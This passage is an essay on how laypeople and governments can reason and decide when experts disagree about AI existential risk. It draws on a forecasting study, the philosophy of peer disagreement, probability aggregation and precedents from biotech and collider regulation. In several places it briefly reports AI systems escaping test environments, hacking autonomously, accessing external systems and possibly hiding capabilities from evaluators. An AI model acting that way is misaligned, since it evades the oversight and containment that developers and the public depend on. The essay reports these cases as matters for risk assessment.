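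Sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect any crux to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already comes to 0.1%. Participants also found these conditional forecasts hard to make. When asked how high they would put the risk if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, the worried group gave a median of 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour.

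Most of these questions can't be answered "no" until the end of 2030, but they could be answered "yes" sooner. The escape of OpenAI's model in 2026 bears on two of them. One asked whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power, and autonomous hacking counted as seeking power. The answer may depend on whether OpenAI's response counts as disabling the system. Even if the answer is "yes", the medians would still be far apart, at 30% and 0.2%. The escape doesn't settle the METR question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models can do all three things on its list. Nate Soares, one of the five named alignment researchers, co-wrote a 2025 book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which doesn't suggest that he has halved his estimate.

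### Different centuries and different defaults

The two groups gave much closer estimates when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. The question covered whether AI or its misuse would cause extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result, remarking that even some sceptics think there is a real chance of catastrophe within a millennium.

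The wider definition did more than the longer period to bring the estimates together.

| Outcome | Worried | Sceptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Any of the wider harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Much of the difference between 20% and 0.12% is therefore about whether a disaster would wipe out humanity. But the groups also disagree about when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, but sceptics explained that the last few per cent of tasks might take very long to automate, that robots lag behind software, and that people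 might decide not to deploy such systems widely. Sceptics can therefore expect powerful AI this century without conceding most of the argument.

Part of the disagreement was about which outcome needs explaining, rather than about AI itself. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity's sudden disappearance would need special explanation. Worried participants began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, so they thought humanity's survival alongside something cleverer would need explaining. One worried participant, called Teshi in the report, observed that the two groups multiply probabilities in opposite directions. Suppose a sceptic thinks five things must go wrong for people to die out, each with a 50% chance. The risk is then about 3%. If a worried person thinks five things must go right for people to survive, again at 50% each, the risk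 is about 97%. Both multiply correctly, but multiplication can't determine whether to list the conditions for extinction or for survival.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Worried participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know what explains this difference, but mention training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. They noticed that sceptics were better at meeting deadlines, which might reflect a difference in personality, but with 11 people in each group it might also be chance.

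### What the arguments turn on

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the dispute through interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They had several language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises supporting them. The models sorted the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions, and judgements about what is desirable. The models also added premises that speakers relied on but did not state. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

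The next step is to compare an optimist's reasoning with a pessimist's and look for claims that can't both be true. LeCun, for example, argued that new dangers have always produced countermeasures, and that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, since it would require extremely complex software to run without an error for a century or more. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

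Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the podcast's guests, whose disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and claims about causes, and seldom from current facts or values. On AI companions, by contrast, guests often disagreed about what counts as genuine human connection and how much it matters. Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs compared, against 37% for AI and jobs. Hopeful and gloomy views about AI and work can both be right if they concern different effects, but such views about survival are harder to reconcile.

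The thousands of pairs make the evidence look larger than it is. They come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, each of which appears in dozens of comparisons, and one interviewer chose all the guests. Speakers also left their values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the language models had to supply many of those values. And the five categories have no obvious place for the difference that Rosenberg and colleagues thought most basic, which is how far to trust a long theoretical argument, because that is a standard for judging forecasts rather than a forecast or a value.

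Still, two very different methods both indicate that the dispute is not mainly moral. This matters because onlookers might otherwise assume that worried researchers care more about humanity, or that sceptics care more about progress, and take the side whose values they share. Evidence can in principle settle a disagreement about causes, but most of the decisive evidence here concerns systems that nobody has built.

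### What peers owe each other

Philosophers have asked how two people should respond to a disagreement when they are epistemic peers, meaning about equally informed and equally able to judge the question. David Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out each person's share. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each friend should become much less confident in their own answer and regard the two answers as about equally likely. Views of this kind are called conciliatory.

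Adam Elga defends a strict version, on which you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose two people judge the finishes of a hundred close horse races and often disagree. If one of them always gave her own judgement extra weight, she would think she had been right in most of the disagreements. She could then conclude that she had better eyesight than the other, without ever having seen a photograph of a finish. Elga thinks this is absurd, and therefore that she shouldn't have given her own judgement extra weight.

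Thomas Kelly objects that giving peers' opinions equal weight ignores how well each person has reasoned. Suppose the evidence about AI supports a risk of 20%, and one peer concludes this while the other misreads the evidence and says 0.1%. If equal weight required both to move to the same figure in between, the peer who reasoned correctly would have to move as far as if she had made a mistake. On Kelly's total evidence view, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and their peers' opinions of it, so the better reasoner may stay closer to her first answer. He accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence. Philosophers call a view steadfast if it allows someone to keep their opinion when a peer disagrees.

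The two groups in the AI project held firm, but that doesn't show that they accepted Kelly's view. Elga himself allows people to hold firm when they don't regard their opponents as peers, which he thinks is common in disputes such as the one over abortion, where the parties disagree about many connected questions. The sceptic who would not follow the alignment researchers even if they changed their minds did not treat them as peers on this subject. Christensen adds that a person's grounds for discounting an opponent should be independent of the reasoning in dispute, which is a hard condition to meet. A worried researcher may discount a sceptic's judgment because she has never worked on the subject or because her earlier forecasts of AI progress were too low, but not because he thinks she is wrong about AI.

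Philosophers also disagree about whether one body of evidence can support more than one rational credence. Roger White argues that it cannot, because if the evidence permitted both belief and disbelief, you might as well take a pill that gave you one or the other at random. Permissivists reply that people can weigh the same evidence by different reasonable standards, such as how much they value simple explanations, and that someone who already has a standard is not choosing at random.

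*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with the same credences must end with the same credences once their views and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The paper notes that the assumption of a shared starting point is doubtful, and it doesn't seem to fit the AI project, where one group began with slow change and the other with extinct animals. The worried group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and the sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, so the worried group's odds are about 200 times higher. If both groups interpreted all the evidence in the same way, their starting odds must have differed by the same ratio, because shared evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. Even a discovery with a likelihood ratio of 100 would only raise the worried group to 96% and the sceptics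 to 11%. Permissivists can say that both groups may be rational. On White's view at least one of them has made a mistake, though the rest of us may be unable to tell which.

### Why the onlooker's problem is different

All these theories concern people who have examined the evidence and formed their own view. Christensen, Elga and Kelly disagree about how much weight such a person should give that view when a peer rejects it. An onlooker who can't judge the technical arguments has little basis for a view of her own, and has to decide how much weight to give each of two strangers' views.

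Kelly's view therefore helps the disputants more than it helps the onlooker. Suppose Yael has read the evidence correctly and is entitled to stay at 22.9%. The onlooker can't tell, because Yael would have sounded just as sure if Blake had been the better reasoner. A researcher may therefore be justified in holding firm while a listener who copies her is not. Similarly, permissivism may excuse the researchers for having different starting points, but an onlooker with no settled starting point still has to find one.

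An onlooker has some advantages, though. She has no public position to defend. She can notice that after eight weeks, capable people understood each other's arguments and still disagreed, which is evidence that the arguments are less decisive than either side thinks. And she may have opinions on parts of the question that don't require technical knowledge, such as how governments react to warnings, on which she is closer to being the researchers' peer.

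### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written for the effective altruism community, defended a strong form of deference in a 2017 essay on epistemic modesty. He distinguishes what seems true to a person on her own judgment from what she should believe all things considered. When forming the latter, he argues, she should treat herself as one fallible judge among many and give her own impression no extra weight just for being hers. Lewis compares brains to sensors measuring the same quantity. A sensible person combines their readings, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors, regardless of which one is her own.

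Some people say that they have studied the arguments and found the experts' case weak. Lewis replies that the experts have usually studied the same arguments, so their opinions already reflect them. Someone who defers to the experts and then adjusts for an argument that impressed her counts that argument twice. Showing that the experts are biased isn't enough either, unless she can also show that she is less biased. Lewis still wants people to share their own impressions, because a group learns more when its members do, as long as they don't act on them.

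Yudkowsky argued against modesty the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks how far to trust experts depends on their incentives to get the answer right. People who think they know better than the stock market are usually wrong, because anyone who spotted a mispriced share could make money by correcting it, but nobody gets rich by correcting a central bank. Yudkowsky sided with economists who said that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he thinks later events proved them right. When standard light therapy failed to relieve his wife's winter depression, he hung up far more lamps than any study he could find had used, and he reports that it worked. He concludes that people should examine each institution's incentives, make bets, and learn from experience how often they can beat the experts. He also thinks it is much easier to pick the right side in a dispute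 between experts than to discover something they have all missed.

That last claim, if true, would help an onlooker in the AI dispute. But in his own examples he could find out whether he had been right, since his wife's mood could improve within weeks and Japan's economy within a few years. His advice to learn from experience gives no such check on a judgement about extinction. Modesty is also hard to apply here, because someone has to decide which experts to be modest towards. A modest onlooker who averages AI researchers will end up much more worried than one who averages superforecasters, and Lewis's comparison with instruments works only if we know roughly how accurate each instrument is. Lewis's advice seems better for anyone tempted by a clever argument of their own, but it doesn't help them choose between groups of experts who have heard all the arguments.

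### Splitting the difference

Suppose an onlooker decides to treat the two groups equally, and rounds their final estimates to 20% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is

(20% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%

She could also take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two sets of odds and taking the square root. In decimals, 20% is odds of 0.25 and 0.1% is odds of about 0.001, so

√(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6%

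Both methods give the groups equal weight, yet one result is more than six times the other. A third method starts from a prior credence, treats each group's opinion as separate evidence and multiplies the likelihood ratios. The last column of the table shows the results if the sceptics had said one in a million, as the lowest forecaster among them did at the end of the project.

| Method | Result | Result if the sceptics said 0.0001% |
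|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| Independent evidence, starting from 1% | 2.4% | 0.002% |

As with the survey answers, the arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the figures is correct but has no idea which. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20%, the overall risk is at least 10%, however sure the sceptics are. The mean is therefore almost the same whether a sceptic says one in a thousand or one in a million.

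The geometric mean fully reflects this difference. It suits someone who thinks that both groups are partly right and that one group's estimate is too high by about the same factor as the other's is too low. However, one extremely confident person can dominate the result, and a single answer of 0% would make it zero whatever everyone else said. Rosenberg and colleagues used this method to combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts of the METR result, but the two forecasts were so close that the choice of method made little difference.

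The third method assumes that the groups reached their opinions independently and that both began from the onlooker's starting credence. But the groups had read the same essays and began with different views of history, so neither assumption holds. Strangely, the method also leaves an onlooker who starts at 10% with a lower final credence than one who starts at 1% (about 0.2% rather than 2.4%), because the sceptics' 0.1% is much stronger evidence against the risk if the onlooker had thought it fairly likely.

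New evidence also affects the two averages differently. Suppose researchers discover something ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The worried group goes from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.1% to 1%. The geometric mean of their new odds gives 14%, which is also what the onlooker would get by updating her old 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the new figures is 36%, but updating her old 10% gives 53%. She can remove the conflict by raising the worried group's weight from 50% to about 74%, because that group thought the discovery more likely. The weighted mean is then also 53%. The arithmetic mean works if the onlooker keeps adjusting the weights according to how well each group predicted the evidence.

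Elga says to give peers equal weight, but he does not say which of these methods to use. None of them corrects for who took part. The organisers chose 11 people from each side, so an average of the two groups reflects that choice. Using randomly chosen AI researchers, or only superforecasters, would change the result of every method.

### What an onlooker can reasonably say

An onlooker can decline to give a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, and that a single probability hides this. Imagine a die with a star on one side and three other sides that may or may not have stars. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. Reporting both figures shows how much is unknown. CSET recommends mathematical methods that do this, calling the lower figure belief and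 the upper one plausibility.

An onlooker who says "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%" is doing something similar but not identical, because those figures are two groups' best guesses, not the lowest and highest figures the evidence allows. Individual participants ended with estimates as low as 0.0001% and as high as 55%, and some people outside the project, such as Yudkowsky, give higher ones. A range wide enough to include everyone would rule out almost nothing. A range from a fraction of a per cent to a few tens of per cent rules out both "zero concerns" and near-certainty, and the onlooker can defend it on the grounds that informed people on each side understood the other's case and weren't persuaded by it.

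She can also suspend judgement about which group is right. This is the natural response if she finds no reason to favour either, and Hardwig thought a layman could do it when experts divide. Suspending judgement is different from disbelief, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who has no view on whether the worried group is right has concluded neither that the risk is negligible nor that it is 50%. If she then lives as if the sceptics were right, she is no longer suspending judgement.

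The onlooker can instead side with one group and give her reasons. She might favour the sceptics because long theoretical arguments about technology have often failed, or the worried group because AI agents have begun to do some of what sceptics said they would need to see. These reasons meet Christensen's condition because she can hold them without first deciding how large the risk is. "The worried people are pessimists" is a poor reason to side with the sceptics unless she would accept "the sceptics are optimists" as an equally good reason to side with the worried group.

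Siding with a group doesn't mean adopting its number. If she thinks it three times as likely that the sceptics' figure is the right one, her estimate is

0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 20% ≈ 5%

and if she favours the worried group by the same margin, it is 15%. To get below 1% in this way she would have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics' figure is the right one. A sceptical onlooker can reject this calculation by arguing that 20% is too high even if the worried group is broadly right, which is a fair objection, but she then needs a figure of her own for that case. Whichever side she takes, she should be able to name something that would make her change it. For many of the sceptics in the project, a finding by METR that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being switched off would have been a reason to raise their estimates tenfold.

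## Deciding while the experts disagree

Someone who can't tell which researchers are right may still have to vote on AI policy or advise a minister about it, and they could be wrong to accept the case for existential risk or wrong to reject it. Philosophers of science call the chance of making either mistake inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the amount of evidence we need depends on how bad each mistake would be. A factory can pass a batch of belt buckles after checking a small sample, because a faulty buckle does little harm. A drug company needs much stronger evidence that its product doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient.

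One reply to Rudner is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do. He had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that the evidence supports that figure. In 2000 Heather Douglas added that scientists face the same problem while they collect the evidence. Pathologists who looked at the same rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. An evaluator deciding whether an AI agent was seeking power or only a better test score may face a similar choice.

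### A threshold for acting

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, the measure is worth its cost when

½ × *p* × 1,000 > 1, or *p* > 0.2%

The two ways of averaging the worried and sceptical groups' estimates gave 10% and 1.6%. The measure saves an expected 50 units at 10% and 8 units at 1.6%. Both savings exceed its cost, so an onlooker can support it without choosing between the averages. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.1%, it saves an expected half a unit, which is less than it costs.

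This result is only as good as the assumptions about the measure, which people also dispute.

| Measure | Worth it above | At 10% | At 1.6% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.1 units, halves the risk | 0.02% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costs 1 unit, halves the risk | 0.2% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Costs 1 unit, cuts the risk by a twentieth | 2% | Yes | No | No |
| Costs 20 units, halves the risk | 4% | Yes | No | No |
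| Costs 1 unit, equally likely to halve the risk or raise it by half | Never | No | No | No |

Two people can agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about a ban. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will consider delay very harmful. Someone who thinks a national ban would only move the research to a less careful country may oppose it however likely catastrophe is. People with very different estimates of the risk may still accept a cheap measure that would almost certainly help, such as requiring companies to report incidents.

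### When the stakes swamp the probability

American judges sometimes use the same comparison to decide whether someone was negligent. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) examined what happens when the possible loss is the whole planet.

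His example was a calculation by Judge Richard Posner about a particle collider on Long Island. Posner put the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He assumed a one in 10 million chance each year, for ten years, that it would destroy the Earth, and he valued that loss at $500 trillion:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

By this calculation, the collider wasn't worth running. Posner admitted that his figure for the annual benefit was arbitrary, so Johnson substituted another arbitrary one. With benefits of $3 billion and a loss of $180 trillion, the collider had a net benefit of $1.1 billion. Johnson then counted everyone who might live before the Sun destroys the Earth, which raised the loss to $3.87 × 10²⁴. With that figure in Posner's calculation, a one in a quadrillion chance of disaster is more than enough to rule out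 running the collider, and if the loss is infinite, any chance above zero is enough.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the story, an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a vastly larger sum. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the stranger can name a sum large enough to make the offer look like a good bet. Nobody has evidence that would distinguish one chance in a quadrillion from one in a hundred quadrillion, yet the two can lead to opposite decisions.

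Most of the dispute about AI isn't like this. People routinely pay to guard against dangers with a one in a thousand chance, and the worked example used a finite loss of 1,000 units. But if a worried researcher responds to an estimate of one in a billion by pointing to trillions of future people, the argument is much like the mugger's. A reader can test it by counting only the people alive today and checking whether the proposed precaution is still worth its cost.

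### What a government can justify

A probability can also be too unreliable to use even if it isn't tiny. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept forecasts of AI catastrophe as an academic activity but object to governments relying on them. A government that restricts people owes them its reasons, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor think it shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a requirement philosophers call public justification. For example, a government might forbid companies to release open models, which anyone can download and run. A forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe wouldn't justify the ban to the people who lose by it unless the forecaster could explain where the number came from.

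Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to explain an estimate of AI existential risk. The first is induction from similar past cases. Car insurers have plenty of these, and although their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they use, that is accurate enough for their purposes. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

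Forecasters can instead deduce a probability from a theory. This helps with asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Some AI forecasters start from the amount of computation in a human brain and assume that an equally capable machine would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption much shakier than the evidence on asteroids, and it can't be used to estimate whether people could control the machine.

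That leaves subjective judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants' written reasons contained the kind of speculation anyone might offer and no quantitative models.

A good track record might make up for missing reasons, as Goldman hoped, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't do so for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Only one event in a hundred exposes the second forecaster's habit, and the penalty is small each time. If the lowest figure a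 forecaster will give is *e*, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows roughly as 1 ÷ *e*⁴ under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score:

1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such overestimates are "simply empirically undetectable". In practice they are right, because detecting them would take far more questions than the 38 in the tournament that events had settled by 2025. But the claim is too strong in principle. The number of questions needed is so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, luck would affect them more equally, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough on the same assumptions, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a chance below 1%.

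They add that people misread the numbers anyway. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure that bewildered experts.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also accept forecasts of nearer milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on those. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they develop their policy advice into a case for resilience, meaning preparations that limit the harm from many kinds of failure. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would make society more fragile.

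### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats beliefs as probabilities. This misses their main point. They largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events, and deny only that a government can use these particular probabilities to justify restrictions. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal reaches a similar view of the evidence. Counting deaths from present AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but people worry about future systems, which may be quite different.

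Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting under the essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, which is a harder objection to answer. The reader adds that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. Another commenter points out that a government can't learn from p(doom) what a policy would change. Companies make their systems more controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean. This matters because the verdict in the table of measures changes with the size and direction of a measure's effect.

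Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the burden of evidence is asymmetric. They say people who want restrictions must answer the charge that forecasts are too high, but they set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low. This is a reasonable rule for protecting people from their government. But people living near a chemical plant don't choose its risks, and a government that lets the plant open owes them reasons too. If a government rejects the measure in the worked example, and doesn't doubt the measure's cost or effect, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. It has no better evidence for that number than the forecasters have for theirs.

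Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that no government should present a 10% probability of extinction as a scientific finding. Their argument doesn't rule out every restriction, because officials can justify some without relying on such a probability. Anyone can assess a report that a company's AI agents broke out of a test environment, and a rule about test environments could rest on that alone.

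### Making developers go first

The opposite approach forbids a company from releasing a powerful system until it has shown that the system is safe. Drug companies already face a similar rule. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases for the most capable AI systems. It defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

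AI companies now say they want binding rules of some kind. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during testing. Three weeks later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on a system's capabilities. The call could be sincere, and it could also suit a large company that can afford the paperwork better than its smaller rivals.

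The difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also arises when developers bear the burden of proof, but with the opposite result. No company could prove that the risk of catastrophe was below one in 10,000, so a law requiring that proof would amount to a ban. If regulators instead had to prove that the risk was above 1% before imposing any restriction, they couldn't do so either, and companies could do as they liked. A workable rule has to require things a developer can show, for instance that a model fails when it tries to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, or that the company can detect and stop an agent that leaves its test environment.

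Somebody then has to judge the safety case. The company's own engineers have an interest in the answer, and government inspectors may have to learn much of what they know from those engineers. Lay readers can check whether the case covers the way the company will sell the system, whether anyone independent ran the tests, and whether the company said beforehand which result would stop the release, but not whether the tests would catch a model that was hiding what it could do. Engineers have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, because that isn't a technical question.

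### A citizens' court in Cambridge

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents to judge a danger that biologists disagreed about. Recombinant DNA research combines DNA from different organisms, often inside bacteria, and some scientists feared that an engineered organism might escape and make people ill. Harvard planned a laboratory for work at P3, the second strictest of four containment levels. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account from a left-wing scientists' group that had helped to raise the alarm, reports that the city council voted 5–4, after two packed hearings, for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also voted to set up a review board.

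In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the members. He decided against mixing advocates from both sides with neutral citizens, because the advocates would spend their time trying to win the others over. He also decided against a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he thought few of them had an open mind. Instead he approached residents with different backgrounds, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The board therefore had some expertise, but it wasn't wholly neutral, because it included the academic Sheldon Krimsky, who was close to Science for the People.

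The nine members met for five months and cross-examined experts from both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. They could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans. Sullivan had given them a narrow question, whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. He asked them to look at things like what would happen in a fire and how anyone would notice if a rule was broken. People can judge much of that without a biology degree.

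In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler (2025) writes that the board worked as a "citizens' court" and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that standard would have led to a ban. The board instead recommended allowing P3 research under extra conditions, and the council adopted the conditions 9–0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, use host organisms that were unlikely to spread to people, and try to find out whether engineered bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments and allowed the city to fine a laboratory $200 a day or close it.

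The Harvard Crimson reported that the board had impressed both George Wald and Matthew Meselson, biologists who disagreed about the research. But David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had banned work that federal guidelines allowed. The board wrote in its report that the possible loss of funds or researchers was "never an issue" in its deliberations. Rudner would have wanted it to weigh that loss, since stopping safe research is also a mistake.

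The loss was smaller than the scientists had feared. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers chose Cambridge partly because the city had already had its fight over DNA research and neighbouring towns had not. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the organism wasn't dangerous, and the worst consequence was embarrassing questions from officials.

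The board had several advantages that a similar board for AI would lack. Federal scientists had already sorted the experiments by hazard, so the board could tighten an existing system and prohibit the most hazardous class without deciding whether the whole field was safe. With AI, the most capable systems cause the most worry and are also the ones companies most want to build. The city could inspect a local laboratory, but it has no power over a model trained in another country. The city's power had limits even in the 1970s, when the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took some of his gene cloning to a British government laboratory.

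### Judges and the black hole

The courts that heard lawsuits over fears that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole did much less than the Cambridge board. Johnson reports that a Swiss action failed because treaties give CERN, the collider's operator, immunity from legal process. The European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a brief email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed another suit for lack of jurisdiction, but wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". When Johnson wrote in 2009, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

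Johnson asked what a judge could have done with that question. Under one American test, a judge can order a temporary halt if the plaintiffs raise serious questions and would suffer far more than the defendant if they turned out to be right. The end of the world easily meets the second condition, so the judge would have to decide whether the questions were serious. The hearing might come ten days after the defendant gets notice. Johnson had far longer to study the physics, and he could follow much of the argument but couldn't say who was right. He thought expert witnesses would generally fear either for their careers or for their lives. General agreement among physicists couldn't settle the matter, because the plaintiffs' complaint was that physicists had misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

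Judges have acted to prevent improbable disasters before. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1946, a Kentucky railway wanted to stop a coal company from mining in a way that might cause a landslide. The experts who testified were evenly split on whether there was a danger, and the trial judge sided with the coal company. The appeals court accepted that the odds were against a disaster but reversed his decision because it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Judges who applied this rule to every technology would have to stop nearly all of them. Johnson worried that courts would let objectors halt any project too complicated for a judge to follow, but also that scientists would be left to judge themselves if courts always declined such cases.

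Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and their methods instead of the physics. A judge could ask how new the underlying theory is, how carefully the scientists checked their work, whether groupthink affected them, and what they stood to gain. Investigators of the space shuttle *Columbia* disaster had blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle. When he applied these questions to CERN, the answers looked unpromising, though he declined to say whether a court should stop the machine.

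The collider has since run for years without harming anyone. This suggests a weakness in Johnson's method, though it doesn't prove him wrong, since a black hole might take a long time to grow. Almost every large scientific project involves ambition, new theory and shared assumptions, so a judge can't use them to tell which projects are dangerous. The questions are more useful for comparing two sets of assurances, and they apply to worried researchers as well as to AI companies.

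Some of the judge's difficulties would be smaller with AI, because AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that investigators can describe, whereas a black hole gives no warning that a layperson could examine. Other difficulties would be larger. Almost all physicists thought the collider safe, and they could point out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and denser stars at higher energies for billions of years. AI researchers are divided and have no comparable natural evidence to cite. An injunction against CERN would also have stopped the only machine of its kind, while an order against one AI company would leave its competitors working.

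### Recent panels on AI

Several groups of citizens have considered AI since 2024, though mostly on questions closer to daily life than existential risk. A jury of 24 people, chosen to represent the Irish population, met from September to December 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes its 25 recommendations, which included strong legislation. The jury's members believed that AI should always work alongside people. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, published with a survey of 734 residents in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* lists cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy as the serious concerns.

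These bodies show that ordinary people can discuss AI and agree on detailed advice. They are weaker evidence that ordinary people could judge a dispute about extinction, because someone can say how they want a hospital to use AI without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is right.

Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI held hearings between June and November 2025. RTÉ reports that its 85 recommendations included a national register of AI risks and a citizens' assembly on AI. The committee was still asking for the assembly in June 2026, according to a Fine Gael press release, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

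Others want to give citizens real power over the technology. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) proposes a more modest plan for the United States. One hundred randomly selected citizens would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three.

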